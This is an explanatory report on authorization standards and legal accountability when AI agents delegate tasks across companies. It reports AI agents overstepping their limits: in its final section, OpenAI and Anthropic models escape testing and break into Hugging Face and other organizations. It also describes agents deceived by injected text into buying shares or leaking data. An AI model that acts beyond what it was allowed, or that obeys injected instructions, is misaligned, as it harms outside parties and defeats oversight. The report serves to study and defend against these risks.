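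The grant works for whoever presents it, so the draft suggests making it short-lived or single-use, or requiring the presenter to identify itself.

The draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues is nearly finished. The IETF's steering group has approved it, and in October 2026 it was waiting for the editors who prepare standards for publication. Its authors work for Okta, Ping Identity, Defakto Security, the research organization MITRE and the NSA. Customers can already build the procedure into Duende's identity server, but Duende has not committed to full support.

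### Authority that can only shrink

Attenuation, the rule that each step may narrow authority but never widen it, can be written as a formula:

Aₙ = U ∩ G ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Aₙ is the authority left at hop n. U is the set of things the user may do herself, G is what she granted to the first agent, and each R is a restriction that someone added at a later hop. ∩ means "only what appears in both sets", so a permission remains only if it appears in every set. At the first hop there are no later restrictions, so the authority is U ∩ G.

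The employee at A may do all three tasks herself, and her grant covers all three.

| Hop | Limit added | Authority left |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employee to B | Her grant: truck, insurance, declaration | Truck, insurance, declaration |
| 2. B to C | Truck, declaration | Truck, declaration |
| 3. C to D | Declaration | Declaration |

If C's agent tried to give D permission to buy insurance as well, the result would be the same, because B had already removed that permission at the second hop.

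Token exchange does not require anyone to do this calculation. The standard lets the identity provider decide whether to make a new token narrower than the old one. Schwenkschuster and colleagues expect identity providers to check that the requested scope is no more powerful than the scope of the token presented. That works if every identity provider in the chain is honest and competent. If C's identity provider mistakenly restored the insurance permission, D would see a valid signature and might have no record of the earlier limit.

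Some experimental tokens prevent their scope from growing. Surapani and colleagues describe one type, macaroons, to which an agent can add conditions, such as a time limit or a permitted recipient, before passing them on. The next holder can't remove those conditions, so nobody has to rely on each company to recalculate the scope. The service that finally receives the token still has to understand every condition. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that some systems use an AI model to choose the initial scope. The cryptography then keeps the scope from growing, but it can't ensure that the model chose the right scope.

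The user's rights can also change while the agents are working. If, after the third hop, A revokes the employee's right to file declarations, U shrinks, but D's token stays the same until it expires. Surapani and colleagues call this authorization decay. They add that an action appropriate as the first step of a task may be inappropriate by the fiftieth, even if the token is still valid.

The formula also treats each permission separately. An assistant with permission to read a calendar, a location history and an address book can combine them to infer a relationship that none of the three discloses alone. Intersecting the permissions would not reveal this problem.

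### Signed evidence from each participant

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a service to verify the history of a request. Prasad, Krishnan and their colleagues work for Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefónica and the networking company Aryaka.

In the stronger version of the scheme, each program that passes work on signs a statement naming the subject, the next recipient, the time and the actors visible to it. The statement also contains a digital fingerprint of the previous step, so altering an earlier step would break the match with later ones. The identity provider rejects statements signed outside a short window, typically about a minute. In the weaker version, the identity provider vouches for the chain and the programs sign nothing.

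Either version can disclose the whole chain, a selected part or only the current actor. The draft gives a case for each:

- Before an emergency change to critical infrastructure, every system needs to see that an engineer asked for it and that two other people approved.
- In a confidential review of a merger, the chief executive may need to know who contributed, though the contributors may not learn about each other.
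- In a bank's payment system, the fraud check needs to know only that the sanctions check called it.

A program joins the chain only when it passes the work on, not when it receives a token. The recipient may sign an acknowledgment that it has accepted responsibility for that hop.

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a valid chain does not show that the request is safe or that the company's business rules allow it. The scheme prevents some but not all confused deputy attacks by requiring an identity provider to check that the program exchanging a token was its intended recipient. The researchers also note that later proof depends on companies keeping the signed statements and the old keys needed to verify them.

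Their draft is an individual submission that expires on December 17, 2026 unless someone renews it, and it has competitors. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would make different kinds of OAuth token describe actors consistently. A companion draft would have each visible participant sign its own step. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) uses one field for the current actor and another for how authority reached that actor, and so far handles only chains without branches. Companies are unlikely to benefit much until the groups settle on one format, since a signed history is of little use to a partner whose software can't read it.

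### Putting the employer in charge of connections

An employee who connects two business applications normally approves the connection on a consent screen. According to *ID JWT Authz Grant* (Parecki, 2026), the identity provider she uses to sign in to both applications doesn't see that connection. Her employer may therefore learn of it only by checking each application's settings.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a later version of the same draft, proposes routing the request through the employer's identity provider. The first application gives the provider evidence of the employee's sign-in and asks for a grant, which it then presents to the second application. The second application already trusts the provider for sign-ins. The employer's policy determines whether the connection goes ahead, and the employee sees no consent screen.

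The approach is informally called Cross App Access. The OAuth working group has adopted the draft, which employees of Okta and Ping Identity helped write. Okta said in 2025 that it would offer the feature to selected customers.

This would have let Vercel block Context.ai centrally, but only if Vercel had also stopped staff from connecting tools through consent screens, which is how the employee connected Context.ai. The approach also makes the employer's identity provider a more valuable target, because more depends on it.

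### Rules in the two main agent protocols

Use of the Model Context Protocol, which the Agentic AI Foundation now oversees, is growing quickly. A study cited by Surapani and colleagues counted 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. The count doesn't show how many of those tools are in regular use or require authorization.

As the first section described, a tool server that uses the protocol's authorization rules must reject tokens issued for other servers. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that, under the protocol, an agent that had signed in to a server could use every tool there without a separate check for each one. They also found that a request to a tool carried no reference to the approval that justified it, so an investigator could not trace a harmful action back to the person's consent.

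Agent2Agent, which the Linux Foundation now hosts, leaves authorization mostly to other standards. An agent publishes a card listing its skills and how to authenticate to it, and its operator can sign the card. The signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but no outside party confirms that what the operator wrote is true.

Otsuka and colleagues finished their survey before the Model Context Protocol's July revision, so some of their findings may not apply to the current version. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes both protocols as standardizing authentication and coarse scopes, while research systems tie authority to individual operations.

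### Approvals and payment mandates

When an agent asks its user "Shall I send $5,000?", the bank gets no evidence that she agreed, or that the agent described the payment correctly. DeCock reports on an early draft that would let the bank demand such evidence. The bank refuses the agent's request and returns a signed description of the payment. The user's software sends this description to an identity provider, which finds the right person to approve it and issues a token for that payment alone. The agent can't change the description without invalidating the bank's signature.

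The approver might be the user, the account owner or a company's compliance department. The design depends on people reading what they approve. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests tire approvers and lead to broad "remember my approval" settings that undo the protection.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express. The protocol uses mandates, which are signed records of what the buyer authorized before the purchase. A mandate can set conditions for a later purchase, such as a maximum price, or list the exact goods the buyer has approved. The merchant and the payment company can check the purchase against the mandate instead of trusting the agent's account of it. At launch, Google published a specification and sample code, but not a payment service for consumers.

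### Telling partners that access has ended

The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), from the OpenID Foundation, lets one organization notify another of changes that should affect access, such as a user's session ending, a credential changing or a device no longer meeting security rules. The recipient can then cut off access without waiting for a token to expire.

The main specification, which the foundation published in 2025, defines eight kinds of event but leaves many technical choices open, so two products that follow it may not work together. In summer 2026, the foundation's working group recommended a stricter profile to fix this and scheduled a members' vote for September 26 to October 10. DeCock hopes the profile will increase adoption, which suggests that use is still limited.

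Notices go to organizations that have subscribed to them. If A disables the employee's account, A could notify B within seconds, but C and D would find out only if B and C passed the notice on. Surapani and colleagues list how quickly partners learn of a revocation among the unsolved problems of working across organizations.

When many customers share an agent, revoking access can also cut off too much. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a research system that removes a single link from a map of who delegated to whom. A shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid route leads to it. In the freight example, A's departure would end C's work for A without stopping its work for B's other customers.

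### Who backs each proposal, and who uses it

NIST, the US standards agency, has so far published plans but no protocol. In February 2026 it released a concept paper on authenticating agents, authorizing them, keeping records that nobody can later deny, controlling prompt injection, and governance. That month its Center for AI Standards and Innovation also launched an initiative to turn such work into standards that let different companies' products work together. The concept paper contained no guidance on implementation when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April.

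| Proposal | Backers | Status in 2026 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | IETF | Standard since 2020 | Available in identity products |
| Chaining across domains | Authors at Okta, Ping Identity, Defakto Security, MITRE and the NSA | Approved; awaiting publication in October | Possible to build on existing products |
| Verifiable actor chains | Authors at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefónica and Aryaka | Individual draft from June | Still a proposal |
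| Cross App Access | Authors at Okta and Ping Identity, and one independent | Working group draft from May | Announced by Okta for selected customers |
| Model Context Protocol authorization | Agentic AI Foundation | Revised in July | Protocol in wide use; developers choose whether to turn authorization on |
| Agent2Agent | Google, Linux Foundation | Published protocol | In use, with authorization left to other standards |
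| Payment mandates | Google and more than 60 partners | Public specification since September 2025 | Sample code at launch |
| Shared revocation signals | OpenID Foundation | Main specification final; stricter profile sent to a vote | Limited |
| Agent identity work | NIST | Concept paper and standards initiative | Nothing to deploy as of April |

The parts in widest use are the ones that handle a single connection. The proposals that cover a whole chain are mostly drafts.

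### What the surveys find missing

In April, Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that could prove, at the third or fourth hop, which person had authorized which agent to take which action. When a request passes from organization A through B and C to D, D's token names the employee at A, but D got her name from C, which got it from B, and A signed nothing that D can check. Signed actor chains could help if the employee's device signed the first step, but organizations further along would then have to trust a stranger's key from a company they have never dealt with. A payment mandate contains the buyer's own authorization, but only for a purchase.

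Logs are no easier to connect. Suppose a customs office rejects the declaration and A wants to know why. B, C and D each have part of the answer, but no standard ensures that their records use the same format or task identifier. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 24.4% of organizations reported full visibility of communication between agents. Prasad and colleagues would give each workflow one identifier that is kept across every hop, so all three companies could at least search for it. They leave open how to connect branches when an agent divides a task among several others, so an investigator would have to reconstruct those from each company's records.

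A shared identifier can't recover records that a company has already deleted, which was a problem in several of the breaches.

Differences in what a scope means are probably the hardest of these gaps to close, because organizations must agree about businesses as well as software. An attenuation check compares only names, so if B uses "file declaration" to mean one form for one pump, and D uses it to mean any customs document for that customer, the check passes even though the authority has grown. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that services lack the shared vocabulary to compare meanings automatically. Schwenkschuster and colleagues say that both sides must agree on what the information means, but deliberately do not define its format.

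More detailed scopes would reduce the ambiguity. Surapani and colleagues note that a permission such as "read files" does not specify which documents may be read, for what purpose, who may receive them or when the task ends. An existing OAuth extension can carry details like an amount and a recipient, and the draft for approving payments uses it. Companies in one industry could agree on which details to include for common transactions, but a general assistant may receive tasks for which nobody has defined them.

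Disclosure is worked out in more detail, since actor chains let an identity provider choose how much to reveal. C may not want D to learn that B is its customer, but if D accepts declarations only from approved shipping vendors, C has to reveal B. A token that names only the current actor can't support a decision about earlier ones, and Prasad and colleagues tell services not to guess at what is hidden. The company that holds a token can also read it before passing it on, so in the basic design a token can't carry information to D that C isn't allowed to know. A workflow identifier that helps investigators also lets anyone who collects enough tokens link the activities of several companies.

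### Stolen keys, stolen tokens and deceived agents

Each of the breaches and demonstrations described earlier was caused by a stolen signing key, a stolen vendor token, or text that deceived an agent. The table's assessments are based on each mechanism's design, since the newer ones have little history of use. The table includes proof of possession, which requires a program to sign each request with a private key as well as present its token. It omits NIST's work because that work does not yet include a mechanism.

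| Mechanism | Stolen signing key | Stolen vendor token | Deceived agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of actors in token exchange | Untouched; a thief can invent the history | Untouched if the thief uses the token directly | Untouched, but the record names the agent |
| Attenuation | Untouched; a thief can write a wider scope | Limited to the token's scope | Limited to the agent's scope |
| Chaining across domains | Untouched; partners accept forged grants | Limited by short lifetimes | Untouched |
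| Proof of possession | Untouched | Stopped, unless the thief has the private key too | Untouched |
| Verifiable actor chains | Limited, if someone checks the actors' signatures in time | Limited; extending the chain needs an actor's key | Untouched |
| Cross App Access | Untouched | Limited; the employer can refuse new grants | Untouched |
| Model Context Protocol rules | Untouched | Limited to one tool server | Untouched |
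| Agent2Agent's signed cards | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Payment mandates | Limited, if the buyer signs with a separate key | Limited to the signed terms | Limited to the signed terms |
| Shared revocation signals | Limited, once someone notices | Limited, once someone notices | Limited, once someone notices |
| Approval demanded by the service | Untouched; a thief can forge the approval | Stopped for actions that need approval | Stopped, if the approver spots the problem |

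Signing keys remain the weak point because nearly every mechanism relies on an identity provider's signature. Chaining could extend the damage from a stolen key, because someone who stole the one B's identity provider uses for grants could request access at every partner that trusts B, as any user those partners recognize. A partner can reduce the risk by limiting which users and permissions it accepts from B.

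Signed actor chains offer some protection because the thief would also need the agents' private keys. But a service would have to check the signatures before acting. If it trusted the identity provider and left the signatures for a later audit, it would discover the forgery only after the harm was done. Prasad and colleagues also concede that their scheme can't block every false token when an identity provider and one of its own programs cooperate.

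The standards help more with stolen vendor tokens. The Gainsight thieves used tokens that were more than two years old, and tokens that expired after a minute would have been useless to them. But short lifetimes and proof of possession do little against an intruder who controls the vendor's live systems. The employer's ability to refuse further grants matters more then, provided someone has noticed the intrusion.

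A deceived agent still presents its own valid token and signs with its own key, and every record identifies it correctly. In Unit 42's demonstration, a signed chain would have accurately recorded that the financial assistant bought ten shares for its user. A mandate that covered only the user's news request, or a broker that required her approval, would have stopped the purchase. Mandates protect less when their terms allow the harmful action. If a buyer authorizes any pair of running shoes under $200, and a dishonest web page persuades her agent to choose a poor pair at $199, the purchase still complies with the mandate she signed.

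Approval also works only when the agent must request something from a service. In EchoLeak, the data could leave through Copilot's answer to an employee's question, so no service received a separate request that it could have held for approval.

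## Who is accountable when a delegation chain crosses companies

A complete record of a delegation chain would show who passed authority to whom, but not who has to answer for any resulting harm. The company "responsible" for a breach may mean the one that could have prevented it, the one that must notify others, the one that must pay or the one that must explain it in public, and these can all be different companies.

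Suppose pump maker A again uses vendor B's shipping agent and keeps its customer records on cloud platform P. An A employee gives the agent access to the records so it can look up addresses. A thief then steals B's stored tokens and uses them to download the records of 10,000 of A's customers.

| Party | Could have prevented it by | Must notify | May have to pay | Will have to explain to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
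| Employee | Granting narrower access | Her employer, if she notices | Rarely, since employers usually answer for mistakes at work | Her employer |
| Employer A | Restricting what staff can approve | Regulators and customers, depending on the data | Its customers | Customers, regulators and the press |
| Vendor B | Protecting the tokens | A | A, and sometimes A's customers | Every company whose tokens it held |
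| Platform P | Refusing tokens from unfamiliar addresses | A, once it learns of the theft | A, if P broke its own promises | Its users, especially if it cuts B off |
| A's customers | Giving A less data | Nobody | Whatever they can't recover from the others | Nobody |

Company A has to answer to its customers even though Company B lost the tokens. If an outsider had instead deceived B's agent with a message, B could have prevented the harm by requiring approval before the agent sent records out, but A would still have to tell its customers what happened.

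Several sets of rules apply to this chain, and they differ in who can use them.

| Rules | Who can enforce them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The parties that signed | Binding as written, with some legal limits |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Regulators and affected people | Applied since 2018 |
| US negligence law | People and companies that suffered harm | Varies by state |
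| US breach-notification laws | Mostly state attorneys general | In force in all 50 states |
| US laws on electronic agents | Parties to a transaction | Model state law adopted by 49 states; federal law since 2000 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Individuals, not companies | Covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 |

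### Contracts and liability caps

B's contract with A probably covers most of the four questions. It may require B to protect A's data, report a breach within a fixed number of hours and help A investigate. It usually also caps what B has to pay, often at the fees A paid over the previous 12 months, and excludes indirect losses such as lost sales. Customers with more bargaining power may negotiate a higher cap for data breaches.

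Suppose B has 300 customers, including A, that each pay $40,000 a year, and a breach costs each of them $500,000. If B's liability is capped at one year's fees, A recovers $40,000, or 8% of its loss. Removing the cap might not help much, because the 300 customers would together claim $150 million, and B's entire annual revenue of $12 million would cover the same 8%. Unless B has insurance or wealthy investors, it can't pay the rest.

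Courts don't always hold a customer to a contract's cap on liability. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike software update disabled computers around the world. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, which a cap often doesn't cover. A customer could make a similar argument if a vendor had ignored clear warnings about its token store, though Delta's case involved no stolen token or AI agent.

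Contracts also generally bind only those who sign them. A's customers have no agreement with B, and Vercel had no business contract with Context.ai when a Vercel employee connected that company's tool. After the Drift thefts, the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte suggested in *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* that clients ask their vendors whether sensitive information they had exchanged was stored in any application connected to Drift. A vendor can answer only if it knows what its applications are connected to.

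### Personal data under EU law

Under the GDPR, the controller is the company that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. A is the controller of its customers' records. B is a processor if its agent uses them only on A's instructions, and any company that B hires to handle them, such as a hosting provider, is a sub-processor. A processor that decides for itself what to use the data for becomes a controller, with a controller's duties.

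B needs A's written authorization to hire a sub-processor. The authorization can be general, as long as B tells A about changes and gives A a chance to object. B must impose the same data protection duties on the sub-processor, and remains fully liable to A if the sub-processor fails to meet them. The board of EU data protection regulators went further in an October 2024 opinion, saying controllers should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available. This is one of the few rules that directly address transitive trust, but it doesn't give A control over a company several steps away.

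The rules are written for cases where A knows it has hired B. When an A employee signs up for an AI tool on her own, there may be no processing agreement, no list of sub-processors and nobody at A to receive B's warnings, but A is still responsible for the security of the records.

After a breach, a processor must tell the controller "without undue delay". The controller has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The controller must also tell the affected people if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches.

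The 72-hour limit covers only the controller's notice to the regulator. If a sub-processor takes five days to tell processor B, B takes four to tell controller A, and A uses its full three days, the regulator hears on day 12. The sub-processor and B may have broken their duty to avoid undue delay, but neither has missed a fixed deadline. In a case like Context.ai's, where the company learned of the probable token theft only the month after it found the intruder, the controller's 72 hours might not begin for weeks.

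People harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation from a controller or a processor, but a processor is liable only if it broke the duties the GDPR places on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. If A and B are both responsible, a customer can recover the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. This suits a delegation chain because a customer who has never heard of B can still be compensated.

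In a December 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't prove that a controller's security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was adequate. It also held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm. Under this ruling, A could defend itself by showing that it had limited B's access and reviewed it. An "Allow All" grant that nobody checked would be much harder to defend.

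### Negligence and breach notices in the United States

A customer who sues a company for negligence in the United States generally has to show that it owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused her harm as a result. Causation gets harder to prove with each company in the chain. B can blame the thief, A can blame B, and P can point out that it accepted a valid token. The thief's crime doesn't automatically excuse the companies, because a court may decide that they should have foreseen it.

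Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, particularly where the parties could have addressed the risk in a contract. That rule could leave A with only its capped contract claim against B. Individuals whose records were copied but never misused may struggle to sue in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people seeking damages need a concrete harm, and that the risk of future harm isn't enough by itself.

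Some statutes let people claim damages without proving a loss. California lets residents claim between $107 and $799 each when a business's unreasonable security exposes certain kinds of unencrypted personal data. If all of A's 10,000 customers qualified, A would face claims of at least $1.07 million.

State breach notification laws usually require the company that owns the data to tell the affected residents, and a company that only stores it to tell the owner. Since January 2026, California has generally required notice to residents within 30 days. The laws cover only listed kinds of personal information, such as a name together with a Social Security number. The names and business addresses in A's shipping records might not qualify. An API key that a company pasted into a support case might not either, although a thief could do far more with it than with an address.

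### Promises and purchases made by agents

In the law of agency, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal, with the principal's consent. Software can't be an agent in this sense because it has no legal personality. When B's program books a truck with freight company C, a court looks for the person or company behind the program.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no human knew what they had agreed to. It defines an electronic agent as a program that starts or answers transactions without a person reviewing them. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but it applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable" to the person it is supposed to bind.

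A dispute would probably arise over that condition. Suppose B's agent books ten trucks instead of one. C dealt with B and accepted B's credential, so B would probably be bound. A would be bound only if it had authorized B to contract for it, or had led C to think it had. If C's own agent had tricked B's into ordering the extra nine, C would have trouble enforcing the booking. Under the statutes, software can make a contract, but there is no rule for software that someone else has deceived.

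*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case on a company's responsibility for its software's statements. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's website chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that said the opposite, and the airline refused the discount. In its defence, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

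Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

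The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot represented only the company whose website it was on. The case supports the view that a company can't blame its own software, but it doesn't show how to divide responsibility when company A's customer relies on an answer from company B's agent that came from company C's agent.

### The EU's AI Act and product liability rules

The AI Act mainly regulates providers, which develop AI and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it in their work. In the pump example, B is the provider of the shipping agent and A is a deployer. The company that supplies the underlying model has separate duties, which for the most powerful models include assessing and reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. The Act's strictest rules for AI systems cover listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring,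 so they probably wouldn't apply to an agent that books trucks.

The Act lets authorities impose fines, but it doesn't give A's customers a right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but dropped it in 2025.

The revised Product Liability Directive fills a small part of the gap. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. To help people who can't see inside the software, it lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The manufacturer owes an injured person the same amount even if an attacker exploited the defect, and can't exclude this liability by contract.

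Only individuals can claim under the directive, so A, as a company, cannot. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. It doesn't cover privacy violations or purely financial losses. A customer whose family photographs were erased by a defective agent might have a claim, but the customers whose records the thief copied from A would generally have to rely on the GDPR.

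Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. The old rules continue to cover products already on the market by then, so one delegation chain may include products subject to different rules.

### The suits over Salesforce and SolarWinds

People whose data passed through Salesforce have tried to hold it liable, even though they dealt with one of its customers. TechNadu's *Salesloft Drift Breach Extends to Other Connected Systems, Salesforce Sued* describes a proposed class action over the data of more than 1.1 million customers of the insurer Farmers Group. The plaintiff, Malcolm Scott, alleges that Salesforce broke data protection and consumer privacy laws, and calls the intrusion "hub-and-spoke", with Salesforce as the hub.

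That description fits the plaintiff's case better than it fits the facts known so far. Scott alleges a breach in March 2025, five months before thieves used Drift's tokens, and attributes it to either compromised customer tokens or phishing. The defendant would differ depending on the cause. Phishing could be mainly the fault of a company whose employee approved a harmful application, while stolen tokens might be the fault of whoever stored them. A court has not yet tested these allegations, so the filing shows that a platform can face such claims but not that it will lose.

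The main US government case over SolarWinds ended without a penalty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, including those about how SolarWinds described the attack after discovering it, but allowed claims about a security statement on its website to continue. On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the remaining claims and can't bring them again.

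In October 2024, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast, which had all used SolarWinds's software, agreed to pay the SEC almost $7 million in total to settle findings that they had played down intrusions into their own systems. The SEC found that Unisys, which paid $4 million, had described its risks as hypothetical when it knew that intruders had taken data. The four companies neither admitted nor denied the findings.

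The outcome reflects securities law, which holds companies liable for misleading their investors, not for causing a breach. A company far down the chain can be blameless for an intrusion and still be liable for misleading investors about it. SolarWinds paid $26 million to settle a separate shareholder suit, but that money compensated investors, not the organizations whose networks the intruders had entered.

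### Amazon v. Perplexity

A user's permission doesn't necessarily require another company to give the user's agent access. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are disputing this in US courts. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. When asked to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon.

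Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon on March 9, 2026, finding "strong evidence" of unauthorized access. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data its agents had obtained. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit appeals court held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court suspended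 her order while it considered the case.

On August 4 a panel of three judges cancelled the order. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the ruling depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" does so without permission, and the panel read that word to mean a person or company, not software. It held that the user accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as her tool. Judge Eric Tung had earlier suggested another view, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. According to Stockopedia, he said that much of the case depended on the right analogy.

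The panel also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, called the ruling legally and technically correct. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the decision may give AI developers some protection.

The protection is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the panel as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The panel decided only whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon within the meaning of the hacking laws. It did so on preliminary evidence and left other claims open. Rijo writes in his summary that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic, but the opinion does not go that far.

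Ropes & Gray advises that an agent that contacts another company's servers directly may be treated differently from one that works through the user's browser. In the pump example, B's agent runs on B's servers and calls C's from there, so B couldn't count on the ruling. Most agents in this kind of delegation chain work like B's agent rather than Comet.

The ruling doesn't protect the user either. The panel said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. He sees a danger in letting websites turn any preference into a legal barrier, because people would have to check the rules of every service they visit. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a company that has clearly refused such agents.

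A company can also win such a case by proving breach of contract. Ropes & Gray notes that LinkedIn lost an appeal under the hacking law against hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in 2022 with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

Amazon has also turned to contract law. On September 10, the appeals court rejected another of its attempts to stop Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint based on contract law eleven days later. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If the accusation is about how Comet communicates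 with Amazon, it could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling.

Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before it filed that complaint. Amazon says Meta had declined to remove the Amazon store from Muse. It objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and keeps whatever users share in secure storage. A service can refuse an agent while the law is still unsettled, as long as it can recognize the agent.

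### OpenAI's agent at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent entered other organizations' systems without their permission. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, detected an intrusion that month. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. The intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with its public models and was still checking whether partners' or customers' data had been affected.

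The company informed law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. The company didn't say in that disclosure whose agent it was.

On July 21, OpenAI said that one of its models had caused the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). OpenAI promised to support a joint investigation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but said that no single company working in secret could solve AI safety (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

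The first account was incomplete. Abdullahi (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, reported on July 30 that OpenAI had disclosed that its agent accessed four more public services. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, adds in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) that the agent had reached customer environments hosted by other AI infrastructure companies. Those customers had chosen a hosting company, not OpenAI, and could not have known that an OpenAI test could affect them.

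| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed or acted | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An AI agent had entered some of its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI | The agent was running on OpenAI's models during a test |
| July 30 | OpenAI, in reports published that day | The agent had accessed four more services |
| August 26 | Axios | OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach |
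| October 14 | European Commission | It had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information |
| December 4 | Bloomberg | Formal investigations could open in December or January |

OpenAI was best placed to prevent the harm because it ran the test and was responsible for containing the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes that responsibility harder to dispute. OpenAI said the models behaved this way because they were trying to complete cybersecurity tests. That may explain their behavior, but Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in them.

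Under the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the agent would be OpenAI's tool and OpenAI would be its user. That alone wouldn't establish a violation of the US hacking law, which requires intentional access. OpenAI started the agent intentionally but says it was running a test, and the *Amazon* panel had no reason to decide how the law treats a tool that goes somewhere its user didn't send it. A negligence claim would avoid the question of intent because it depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Bot Mutiny's list of OpenAI incidents includes a Hugging Face lawsuit, so a court may have to consider who pays.

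Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which its Claude model reached the internet during testing and got into three outside organizations. According to Euronews, as summarized by Bot Mutiny, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, asked both companies for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

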